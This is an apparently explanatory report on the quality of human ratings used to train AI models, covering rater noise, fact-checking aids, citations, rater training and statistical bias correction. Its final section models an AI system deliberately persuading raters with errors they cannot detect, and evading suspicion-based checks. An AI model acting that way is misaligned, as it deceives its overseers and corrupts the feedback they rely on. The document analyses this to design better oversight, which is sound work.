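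Noise and bias can be hard to tell apart in real data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. These reversals may be noise, which more ratings would remove. But in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

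Developers can spend more time on some answers than on others. With the same 1,000 hours, they could spend one minute rating each of 30,000 answers and then ten more minutes on each of 3,000 of them. Suppose 2,000 of the 30,000 answers contain an error that a quick rating misses and a ten-minute check catches. If developers pick the 3,000 at random, the checks will find about 200 of these errors. If the selected answers are four times as likely as average to contain one, the checks will find about 800.

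Extra time could go to comparisons where raters have only a slight preference, since those preferences are the least stable. A cheap AI model could also help choose which comparisons get more time. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that three small models, used to grade educational assessments, were less confident on items that human scorers took longer over. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to −0.43, and a thousand decisions cost between $0.30 and $1.64.

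Both methods find answers that seem difficult, but a convincing error may seem easy, and raters may approve it quickly, unanimously and by a wide margin. Developers therefore also need to spend some of the ten-minute checks on long, confident answers that raters agreed about, and some on answers picked at random. Random checks are the least efficient way to find errors, but they let developers estimate how often a quick approval is wrong.

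## Search and fact-checking tools for raters

Search engines and AI fact-checkers can give ordinary raters some of an expert's knowledge. But raters may find a bad source, ignore a good one, or accept a tool's verdict without judging the answer themselves.

### The steps of a fact check

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI tool that Google DeepMind built to fact-check single sentences. It follows five steps that a careful person would also follow, each of which can go wrong: it splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, judges each claim, and combines the verdicts.

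Splitting can lose context. To check "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", the checker must first work out from the rest of the answer that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen. Splitting can also lose the link between claims. The Mercury answer correctly says that Mercury is closest to the Sun and moves fastest, but wrongly concludes that its day must therefore be the shortest. A checker that skipped the conclusion would pass the answer.

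A search tends to return pages that match its query. In one of the paper's illustrations, the checker examines a sentence about strawberries by searching for "strawberries good source of vitamin C", which is a poor way to find pages that contradict the claim.

The checker then has to choose among the results. One quotation gives strawberries 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g, more than the 40 mg an adult needs each day. Another gives a range of 5 to 50 mg, and the low end is only an eighth of the daily need. The checker uses the 58.8 mg figure and returns a verdict of "accurate" with 95% confidence.

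Raters need a rule for claims where a search finds nothing useful. Jain and colleagues let raters mark a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", but counted both as inaccurate. Under that rule, a true claim counts as inaccurate if raters can't find support for it online.

Finally, small mistakes add up when the checker combines its verdicts. Jain and colleagues count a sentence as accurate only if every claim in it is. If a checker applied the same rule to whole answers and had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, an answer with ten claims, all true, would pass 60% of the time, and one with 20 would pass only 36% of the time. Scoring answers by the share of claims that pass avoids this problem, but an answer with nine trivial true claims and one dangerous false one could still score 90%.

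### Nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues tested the checker on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the standard. The researchers also hired online raters, screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, and let them search the web. These raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for the AI checker.

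The checker was much less accurate when it was unsure. To measure its confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and calculated the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common verdict. That share was 62% or less for 280 sentences. The checker judged 60.5% of these sentences correctly, while the raters' combined votes were correct on 71.3%.

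The researchers then tested whether the checker could still help raters with these difficult sentences. They formed ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help, and eight saw different combinations of the checker's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows individual raters' accuracy in five of the groups.

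| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

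(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) Quoted evidence helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Compared with no help, adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by 15 points when the checker was right but lowered it by about 16 points when the checker was wrong. Accuracy fell because raters over-relied on the checker, following its wrong verdicts on sentences they would have judged better alone.

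Raters over-relied on the checker even though the instructions and the labels beside its output warned them that it made mistakes. In a further experiment, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, but raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them. The bonus did raise unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the checker got wrong, from about 61% to 67%.

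The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Quoted evidence was the only one of the nine forms of help that clearly beat no help (p = 0.023). If none of the forms had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still produce a p-value this low about one time in five. Quoted evidence also beat the fuller output, 73.3% to 69.8%, but that difference could be chance too, and raters with more practice later gained nothing from the quotations.

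### Why evidence can work better than a verdict

The checker could only quote text that appeared word for word in its search results, so it couldn't invent evidence. Its reasoning and verdict had no such safeguard. The quotations can still be useful when the verdict is wrong, because raters who read them can catch mistakes they would repeat if they adopted the verdict.

The benefit seems to come from choosing the quotations, since raters who saw only the search results were hardly more accurate than raters without help and took longer than any other group.

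A verdict is worth showing only if it is right often enough. Compared with quoted evidence alone, the reasoning and verdict helped raters by about 7 points when the checker was right and hurt them by about 19 when it was wrong. Assuming those effects stayed the same, raters would do better with the verdict only if the checker were right more than 74% of the time. On these sentences it was right 60.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller outputs worked better on sentences where the checker was more confident, but on those sentences the checker was more accurate than the raters.

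Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar pattern in a different task. They asked 162 people to check 15 AI-generated answers about three science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full articles, another saw three relevant paragraphs for each answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and approval rates.

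| Help | Time per answer | Right verdicts | Correct answers approved | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three groups, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss how many wrong answers people accepted with the explanations. The formulas for sensitivity and threshold give a d′ between 1.8 and 2.0 in every group, and a threshold c of −0.4 with the full article, −0.1 with the paragraphs and −1.2 with the explanation. The explanations made people far more lenient but hardly changed how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

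The study's design probably exaggerated the harm. Participants expected the AI to explain whether each answer was correct, but Irons and colleagues had told it to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. An AI told to look for mistakes would presumably mislead fewer people.

The explanations did the most harm with answers that summarized several points, such as an article's main finding. People who read the full article judged these summaries most accurately, perhaps because an extract of a few paragraphs can leave out something important. The extracts did save time in this experiment, whereas every kind of help in the DeepMind study made raters slower.

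### Sending raters only the doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues also combined the checker with the raters. They accepted the checker's verdict when more than 62% of its runs agreed and sent the other 280 sentences to raters. With unaided raters, this system was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. With raters who saw search results and quoted evidence, it reached 91.3%. Part of that gain may come from practice. Some of these raters had done the task before, and practiced but unaided raters later reached 90.3%.

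By these figures, even perfect raters would have raised the system's accuracy only to 93.5%. The checker made about 236 errors, but raters saw only about 111 of them. The other 125 were in sentences the checker was confident about, which weren't sent to raters. If a developer used such a system to train a model, the model would be rewarded for errors the checker confidently approved, no matter how good the raters were.

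The exact numbers will not carry over to current systems. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, so the results slightly overstate how well the system would do on new sentences. Their checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is several generations old. A newer checker would probably make fewer mistakes, leaving fewer sentences that ordinary raters could judge more accurately than it does.

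### When searching backfires

Searching online can make people more likely to believe something false. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues ran five experiments with popular news articles, some true and some false (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). In the first, encouraging people to search raised the share of false articles they rated as true from about 30% to 36%. In the fifth, which required a search and recorded it with a browser extension, the increase was nearly 11 percentage points.

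In another experiment, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly recognized a false article, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed theirs to false. The researchers repeated this experiment three to six months after the articles came out, long enough for fact-checks to appear, and belief in the false articles still rose by about as much after searching.

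The wording of a query seems to affect whether the search returns unreliable news sites. In about 9% of the recorded searches, people copied the article's headline or web address. When they did this with a false article, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, but none of the searches for "famine" without that word did.

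People who saw only highly reliable sites were about as likely to believe a false article as people who hadn't searched, so reliable results seem to have prevented harm without helping. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiments because the results people saw depended on the search terms they chose.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. Much of the effect may therefore come from people finding other pages that mention a story and becoming more willing to believe it, whether or not it is true. But in the three experiments where people judged each article twice, belief in false news rose more than belief in true news, which suggests that searching also made them worse at telling the two apart.

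Search doesn't always have this effect. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that when 104 people searched for information after watching false videos, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

Raters face less risk when reliable pages are easy to find, as they are for the length of a planet's day. The risk is greater with recent events and fringe topics, where the only pages that use a claim's wording may be the ones that spread it. The model may also have learned the claim from those pages. Raters can probably reduce the risk by searching for the user's question instead of phrases from the model's answer.

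### Whether people open the sources

Many AI systems already attach links to their answers, but these help only the raters who read them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but their click rate was only about 12%. The figure is rough because there were so few students, but their task was close to a rater's.

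People say they are more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 people in the United States who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Even among peer reviewers, 23 of 30 in a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026) didn't check references thoroughly.

People may trust an AI's answer more when it has links, even if they never check them. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link made it seem that the AI "actually went in and did research". In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested this by having 4,927 people read AI search results with or without reference links. The links increased trust whether they were valid or led nowhere useful.

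*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes from a public site where people compare AI systems that search the web. Voters favored answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations that didn't support their claims were associated with approval almost as strongly as those that did (0.273 versus 0.285 in log-odds). These are correlations, and an AI model judged which citations supported their claims. But if voters reward the citations themselves, training on their votes would teach models to add more citations, with little pressure to make sure they support the claims.

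Researchers seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, reports that they clearly prefer citations that are relevant and support the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for length and content. Other things equal, more citations slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning, while more varied sources slightly increased it.

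In a smaller collection, Hou and colleagues found that researchers also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. A rater can notice such a mismatch without opening a source. Raters in both collections had access to the sources, but their votes don't show whether they read them.

Developers can make checking easier by putting the relevant quotation next to the claim, so raters don't have to leave the page. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts for this reason. But a tool that only confirmed the wording of quotations would have passed wrong answers in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, because the trained model supported them with real fragments of the passage.

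### Whole answers, and errors that a search can't settle

The DeepMind study measured whether raters judged single sentences correctly, partly because reliable labels are easier to collect for sentences than for whole answers. But RLHF usually relies on preferences between whole answers, and a rater who finds a false sentence may still prefer the answer that contains it.

The closest test with whole answers used AI judges. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, took pairs of long factual answers and added errors to one answer in each pair. Human raters preferred the answer without the added errors 76.8% of the time, excluding ties. An AI judge with simple instructions did so 63% of the time, and a web-search tool raised this to 81%. With more detailed instructions, which included writing its own answer first,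 the same judge reached 78% without the tool and 80% with it. The detailed instructions alone therefore produced most of the improvement that the tool produced. Findeis and colleagues didn't give the tool to human raters, so its effect on their preferences is unknown.

Raters also can't find some errors by looking things up. Suppose someone asks whether to repair or replace a ten-year-old boiler. A rater can search for how long such boilers usually last, but that won't settle whether "it is past the middle of its life, so replace it" is a good argument. A search also won't reveal that the answer never mentions the warranty, unless the rater thinks to ask about it. And an answer can be misleading even when every sentence is true, for example if it has three paragraphs on the cost of repairs and half a line on the cost of a new boiler.

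In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, the answer about testing microphones had a similar fault, and the scientist called it "accurate but incomplete". Other errors on the researchers' list arise when a model combines several papers badly. A tool that checks one sentence at a time can confirm each sentence and still miss these errors. A rater who reads a good source from start to finish is more likely to notice what is missing, but this takes longer.

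Such errors are common enough to matter. Miroyan and colleagues classified only 19.3% of the requests on their site as factual look-ups, even though the site is for AI systems that search the web. Most of the others asked for things like analysis, recommendations or explanations. Raters can check the facts in those answers, but the quality of the answers also depends on what the model includes and how it reasons.

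If raters catch only the errors they can look up, training will favor the errors they miss. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good, 20% contain a false claim, and 20% mislead by leaving something out. Raters with a search tool take two points off for false claims but don't notice the omissions. If β is 0.5 and all else is equal, the formula for the trained model gives 75% good answers, fewer than 1% with a false claim, and 25% that mislead by omission. Accuracy improves, but about 98% of the remaining bad answers have errors that the tool can't detect.

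## Training and calibrating raters

Developers can also try to improve the raters themselves. Much of this work is called "calibration", a term that covers four procedures that do different things.

| Procedure | What it adjusts | Effect on sensitivity and threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity calibration | How strict each rater is compared with the others | Threshold only |
| Confidence calibration | How sure raters say they are | Neither, because the verdicts stay the same |
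| Style training | How much credit raters give for tone, length or formatting | Mainly the threshold for polished answers compared with plain ones |
| Statistical correction | How much the developer learns from each vote | Neither, because the votes stay the same |

Training can also raise sensitivity, but only if raters learn how to find errors they would otherwise miss.

### Making raters equally strict

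Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, wanted to compare machine translation quality in 14 languages. Different people rate each language, and some are stricter than others. The researchers therefore asked professional translators to score a common set of 1,000 pairs of English sentences as well as the translations in their own language. Earlier raters had agreed on scores for the common set, and the researchers used these to calculate one correction for each language. If the agreed average was 3.0 out of 5 and the raters for one language averaged 3.2, those raters were too lenient by 0.2, so the researchers subtracted 0.2 from that language's translation scores.

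Before the adjustment, translations from Hindi into English scored 4.94 and translations from Portuguese scored 4.61. This was surprising, because Portuguese is closer to English and the system had learned from more than six times as much Portuguese text as Hindi text. After the adjustment, Hindi scored 4.64 and Portuguese 4.65. Across all languages, the correlation between the human scores and an automatic measure of quality rose from 0.797 to 0.854. This is indirect evidence, because the automatic measure is only a rough guide to quality.

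A rater's strictness doesn't matter for training when the same rater compares both answers in a pair, but adjusting for it helps when different raters score different answers. Suppose a rater who is too lenient by 0.4 gives a wrong answer 3.6, and a rater who is too strict by 0.3 gives a correct one 3.4. The corrected scores are 3.2 and 3.7, which puts the correct answer ahead. But if all the raters overrate confident answers, the agreed scores for the common set probably have the same bias, and the adjustment doesn't remove it.

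Many developers try to align raters through discussion instead, which may not be enough. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three raters scored five recorded conversations, discussed their disagreements with a moderator, and then rated 209 recordings. On two of the eight qualities, the strictest and most lenient raters' averages still differed by more than a point out of five. For clarity of speech, the averages were 3.74 and 4.85. The paper doesn't report how far apart the raters were before the discussion, so it may have narrowed a wider gap. The psychiatrists who rated answers about mental health also kept very different standards after 90 minutes of discussion.

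### Matching confidence to accuracy

Calibration can also mean that raters are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Developers can encourage this with a scoring rule that gives raters the best expected score when they report their true confidence. Michael and colleagues used one for their judges, who read other people's arguments about a story that the judges couldn't see. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round.

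Suppose a judge has good reason to be 70% sure of an answer. The table shows what happens if the judge reports that honestly, exaggerates, or claims to have no idea.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −1.35 |

The honest report has the best average, and exaggerating is worse than claiming to have no idea.

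The judges saw the correct answer after every session, and a leaderboard ranked them by their average score. They were still overconfident when they felt nearly certain. In debates where two people argued for opposite answers, judges who ended up at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Across all final judgments in these debates, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. All the judges worked under the scoring rule, so we can't tell from this experiment how much it helped.

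The incentive may have been too weak to correct this overconfidence. The judges' pay didn't depend on their scores, and a judge who is right 88% of the time loses only about 0.12 points per question by reporting 97% confidence instead of 88%.

When raters' confidence is better calibrated, a developer can give doubtful ratings less weight or send those answers for a longer check. But better calibration doesn't necessarily reduce a bias toward polished answers. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that each of 100 answers is correct, and 48 of the 50 plain answers and 32 of the 50 polished ones are correct. The rater is perfectly calibrated overall, since 80 of the 100 answers are correct, but trusts the polished answers too much and the plain ones too little. The developer would notice this only by checking the two groups separately.

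### Teaching raters to discount style

Practice questions with known answers can address this bias. A rater judges a pair in which the polished answer is wrong, then learns which answer was right and why. The practice set also needs pairs in which the polished answer is right. Otherwise raters could score perfectly by always choosing the less polished answer, and a model trained on their ratings would learn to make errors in plain-looking answers instead.

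The earlier signal detection example shows what such practice could achieve. Suppose a rater uses the original rater's threshold for approving polished answers and the stricter rater's threshold for plain ones. After training, the rater uses the midpoint between those thresholds for all answers. Assume that half of the answers are polished and half are plain, and that half of each group are correct.

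| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, polished answers approved | 84% | 69% |
| Correct, plain answers approved | 50% | 69% |
| Wrong, polished answers approved | 50% | 31% |
| Wrong, plain answers approved | 16% | 31% |
| Verdicts that are right | 67% | 69% |

The rater's sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is still 1 among both the polished and the plain answers. Overall accuracy rises by only two points, because the rater now catches more polished errors but misses more plain ones.

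The change could still matter for training. Polishing a wrong answer used to triple its chance of approval and now makes no difference. A model would no longer get better ratings by polishing its errors, even though raters would approve almost as many errors as before. To catch more errors, raters would also need to learn how to find them, for example by comparing a claim with its source.

There seems to be no published trial that trained raters of AI answers in this way and then measured the effect on a model. Such a trial could use the cautious and authoritative answers in which Hosking and colleagues marked the errors.

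### Trials of rater training at work

The closest evidence comes from job appraisals, where managers rate employees. Psychologists have tested four main kinds of training for these managers, including rater-error training and frame-of-reference training. Rater-error training explains common biases, such as being too lenient or relying on first impressions. Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard. *Teaching raters to see*, an overview for health educators, describes it as having raters compare examples of better and worse performance, make practice ratings, receive feedback and discuss their reasoning. This is similar to practicing on questions with known answers, except that the "right" rating is usually one that experts have agreed on.

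Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined many studies and estimated that frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. A 1994 review of less than a quarter as many studies had estimated 0.83. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters.

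Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, tested how long the effect of training lasts. They showed 85 psychology students a video of an office worker over five working days. The students rated the worker's performance from 1 to 9, and three experts agreed on 4.9. The table shows how far the students' ratings were from the experts' on average. The second ratings came four days after the first, with the training in between, and the last came a month later.

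| Training | Before | After | A month later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frame of reference | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rater error | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Combined program | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

(The combined program included frame-of-reference training, rater-error training and practice in observing behavior.)

The students who learned about rater errors raised their average score on a quiz about biases from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10, and still averaged 7.4 a month later. But their ratings didn't move closer to the experts' ratings. People can evidently learn to describe a bias without correcting for it, so just warning raters about long or confident answers may not improve their ratings much.

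The gain from frame-of-reference training lasted a month, but the test was easy. The students saw the same five days of work each time, in a different order, so they may not have become better at rating anyone else. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the researchers assigned people by availability rather than at random. None of the programs improved ratings of a second quality, how much the worker supported colleagues and the organization.

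In a second trial, 42 employees of various organizations rated job performance. After a month, the gap between their ratings and the experts' rating had shrunk from 0.7 to 0.2 points for people who took the combined program, and from 1.1 to 0.9 for people without training. Frame-of-reference training alone was not clearly better than no training in this smaller group.

These trials mostly show a change in how strict the raters were. After a month, the students without training were too lenient, giving an average rating of 5.7, while those with frame-of-reference training averaged 5.1. A student could have come just as close to the experts by lowering every score a little, without getting any better at telling good work from bad. Other studies in this field use separate measures for strictness and judgment, so the average effect of 0.50 may combine improvements in both.

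Part of the benefit of training may come from practice rather than instruction. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) report in *Rater training* that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, in a study that compared the parts of frame-of-reference training with a more rigorous control group than earlier studies had used. The medical education *Guidelines* on observing clinical skills note that supervisors who watch the same consultation apply different criteria, and that training can reduce their limitations as raters but not eliminate them.

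### Practice and voting in the DeepMind study

Raters of AI answers can also improve with practice. In the first round of the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, online raters without AI help judged 75.1% of sentences correctly. By the third round, unaided raters from the same pool judged 82.7% correctly. Their only formal preparation for the task was a short tutorial and a quiz on the instructions, but many had taken part in earlier rounds or done similar work for other teams.

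Raters also slowed down, from 25.2 sentences an hour in the first round to about 13 in the third. The later figure averages four groups, three of which had AI assistance that tended to slow raters down, so the unaided raters were probably somewhat faster. Raters who found the task difficult may also have been less likely to come back. The improvement could therefore come from practice, extra time or a change in who took part. To separate these, researchers would have to follow the same people and control how long they spent on each sentence.

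Majority voting had already raised accuracy in the first round from 75.1% to 80.6%, without any further training. If each of five raters had an independent 75.1% chance of being right about every sentence, their majority would be right 90% of the time. The actual gain was smaller, which suggests that many raters made the same mistakes, and voting can't correct those.

The paper's appendix gives the first-round majority's accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, without explaining the difference. The third-round majority was right 85.8% of the time, so it improved by about five points if 80.6% is correct, but only about one if 84.7% is. If 84.7% is correct, most of the raters' individual improvement came from making fewer random mistakes, which voting would have removed anyway. The third round also had fewer ratings per sentence, which probably reduced the benefit of voting a little.

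### Estimating bias from the votes

Developers can leave the raters as they are and try to remove their bias from the data. Ferrara and colleagues do this by adding one term to the usual formula for comparisons:

p(rater k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ × (g(A) − g(B)))

Here g is 1 if an answer has a chosen feature, such as being the longer of the two, and 0 if it doesn't. θₖ is the bonus that rater k gives to answers with that feature. Training estimates the bonuses while it adjusts the model. When a rater who likes long answers chooses the longer one, the bonus explains part of that choice, so the vote changes the model less, whereas a vote for the shorter answer changes it more.

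A basic limit of the method is that votes can't reveal a bias that all the raters share. Suppose three raters compare many pairs of answers that differ only in length. The table shows two possible explanations of their votes.

| Rater | Chooses the longer answer | Bonus if length is worth 0 points | Bonus if length is worth 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 73% | 1.0 | 0 |
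| 3 | 82% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the third column, length has no value and all three raters overrate it. In the fourth, longer answers are better, and the raters are right on average. Both explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes would make the percentages more precise but couldn't show which explanation is true.

The votes do determine how much the raters' bonuses differ. In both columns, rater 3's bonus is one point higher than rater 1's. When Ferrara and colleagues tested the method with simulated raters, the estimated bonuses correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or higher. But the average bonus, which is the shared bias, has to come from something other than the votes.

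By default, the method in effect assumes that the model used the feature at about the right rate before it was trained on the votes. A developer can also choose a target, such as using the feature in half of all answers. Ferrara and colleagues suggest a third option, using a small set of judgments from raters known to be unbiased.

That set might not need to be very large. Suppose experts with plenty of time judge 400 pairs like the ones above and choose the longer answer 60% of the time. Length is then worth about 0.4 points, plus or minus 0.2, so the three raters' average bonus is about 0.6. But if the experts also overrate length, this calculation will count their bias as real quality.

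Ferrara and colleagues tested the correction on MultiPref, the collection in which raters usually chose the longer answer. Ordinary training on these votes lengthened answers by an average of 96 tokens in a model with half a billion parameters and 68 tokens in one with eight billion. The correction removed 45% to 51% of the increase.

Nobody can tell from the raters' votes whether half was the right amount to remove. An older method designed for length removed 77% to 89% of the increase. Ferrara and colleagues consider this an overcorrection, because the resulting models predicted raters' choices less well when the two answers differed in length than when they didn't. But that test assumes the raters gave length the right weight.

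The correction worked better in the experiment where simulated raters favored answers signed with certain names, removing 81% to 95% of the shift toward those names. The researchers knew that a name adds nothing to an answer, and the model used the different kinds of name about equally often before training, so the default assumption was correct there, but no one has comparable knowledge about length.

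The method also corrects only the features that a developer names and can measure in the text. Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. When Ferrara and colleagues applied the older length correction, at its published strength, to the smaller model, answers shrank to 138 tokens on average, and the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, from 58% before training on the votes. Correcting a preference for invented statistics would be harder, because software would first have to detect which statistics were invented.

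### Removing unreliable raters

Developers can also discard the ratings of people who seem unreliable, but this helps only if they have a good way to identify unreliable raters. If seven of ten raters favor confident answers and the other three check the facts, a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the majority will remove the three who check.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked instead at whether raters agreed with themselves. In one of their datasets, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a rater as inconsistent when they gave two similar requests scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

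Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the majority's judgments about harm, so the labels depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps. The new labels aren't necessarily better. The dataset has no answer key to check them against, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the change would improve a reward model.

The change may largely come from the group becoming stricter when inconsistent raters are removed, since the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The measure itself could create part of this link between consistency and strictness, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A rater who always chooses the more confident answer would also pass a test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such tests can't detect raters who consistently apply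 a different standard, such as taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

Testing raters on questions with known answers is a better way to choose them than measuring consistency or agreement, because someone who approves polished errors can do well on both measures but will fail the test. But luck has a large effect on the result of a short test. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, a rater who is right 75% of the time has a 41% chance of passing, and one who is right 85% of the time has an 83% chance. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 80, the chances are about 15% and 93%.

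## What changes when the model is trying to persuade

Suppose a model makes ten kinds of errors, such as wrong dates, faulty arithmetic and misleading omissions, and raters notice five of them. After the developer hires experts and gives them more time and a search tool, they notice eight. If each error is equally likely to be any of the ten kinds, the share of errors that raters approve drops from 50% to 20%.

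Now suppose the model is deliberately trying to persuade raters and has accurate information about which kinds of errors they miss. At first it makes only errors of the five kinds they miss, and after raters improve, it makes only errors of the two kinds they still miss. Raters approve all its errors both times.

A real persuader would know less than this about what raters miss. If it has that knowledge half the time and errs at random otherwise, the false positive rate falls from 75% to 60%. The remedies still help, but much less than against random errors.

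### What a persuader needs

The example assumes that the model knows the rater's limits, can produce the kinds of error the rater still misses, and gains by making them. Any of these assumptions may be false.

A model might learn what raters miss through its training, published research on rating, or clues in a request. OpenAI reports that models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. But a model can know that people rarely open citations without knowing whether a particular cardiologist will open a given one.

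The kinds of error that raters still miss also have to fit the question. A one-line answer about the length of Jupiter's day, for example, has little room for a misleading omission. Suppose each kind of error could plausibly appear in answers to 20% of questions, independently of the others. A persuader could then find a usable error for 67% of questions if raters miss five kinds, but for only 36% if they miss two. Better raters may also make each error harder to produce, because a false claim that someone can look up has to be one that the search won't expose.

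Raters give an answer they approve of the same reward whether it is right or wrong. A model whose only goal is approval therefore gains nothing by misleading them if it has found the right answer and predicts that they will recognize it. It gains from an error when it can't find the right answer, when finding it takes much more work, or when raters would prefer the wrong one. Better raters make that last case rarer. A model with another goal, such as steering people toward a product, might still gain from an error on a question it could easily answer correctly.

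### Checks that a persuader can't predict

Raters don't have to catch every error to discourage a persuader. Suppose an error that gets through is worth 1 point more than an honest answer, and an error that raters catch costs 9 points. If the chance of detection is p, the persuader's average gain is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

This is negative when p is above 10%, so the error is no longer worth making.

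In the earlier example, raters spent ten more minutes on 3,000 of 30,000 answers. If the developer chose those answers at random and the longer checks caught every error, the chance of detection would be exactly 10%. If the checks caught only half the errors, the chance would be 5% and the persuader would still gain half a point on average. To make the persuader lose points on average, the developer would then have to check more than 20% of answers or raise the penalty above 19 points.

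Choosing the most suspicious answers for these checks catches more errors than choosing at random when the model isn't trying to avoid the checks. But a model that is trying to persuade, and knows how the developer chooses, can write answers that don't look suspicious. It can't avoid random checks this way, so there is good reason to keep some of them even though they find fewer errors per hour. More checks won't deter errors that the longer check also misses.

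Penalties work even if the model calculates nothing, because training responds to the average score. By the formula for a trained model, with β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the error relative to an honest answer by 2.7 if the chance of detection is 5%, and by 0.14 if it is 20%. Unpredictable checks can therefore reduce errors under blind selection too.

### Blind selection moves in the same direction

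The drop from 50% to 20% describes errors made before the model has been trained on the new raters' judgments. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, with ten errors of each of ten kinds. Each round of training replaces half of the errors of the kinds raters notice with correct answers, while the kinds they miss stay as common.

| Rounds of training | Errors if raters notice five kinds | Share that raters miss | Errors if raters notice eight kinds | Share that raters miss |
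| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 75 | 67% | 60 | 33% |
| 2 | 63 | 80% | 40 | 50% |
| 4 | 53 | 94% | 25 | 80% |

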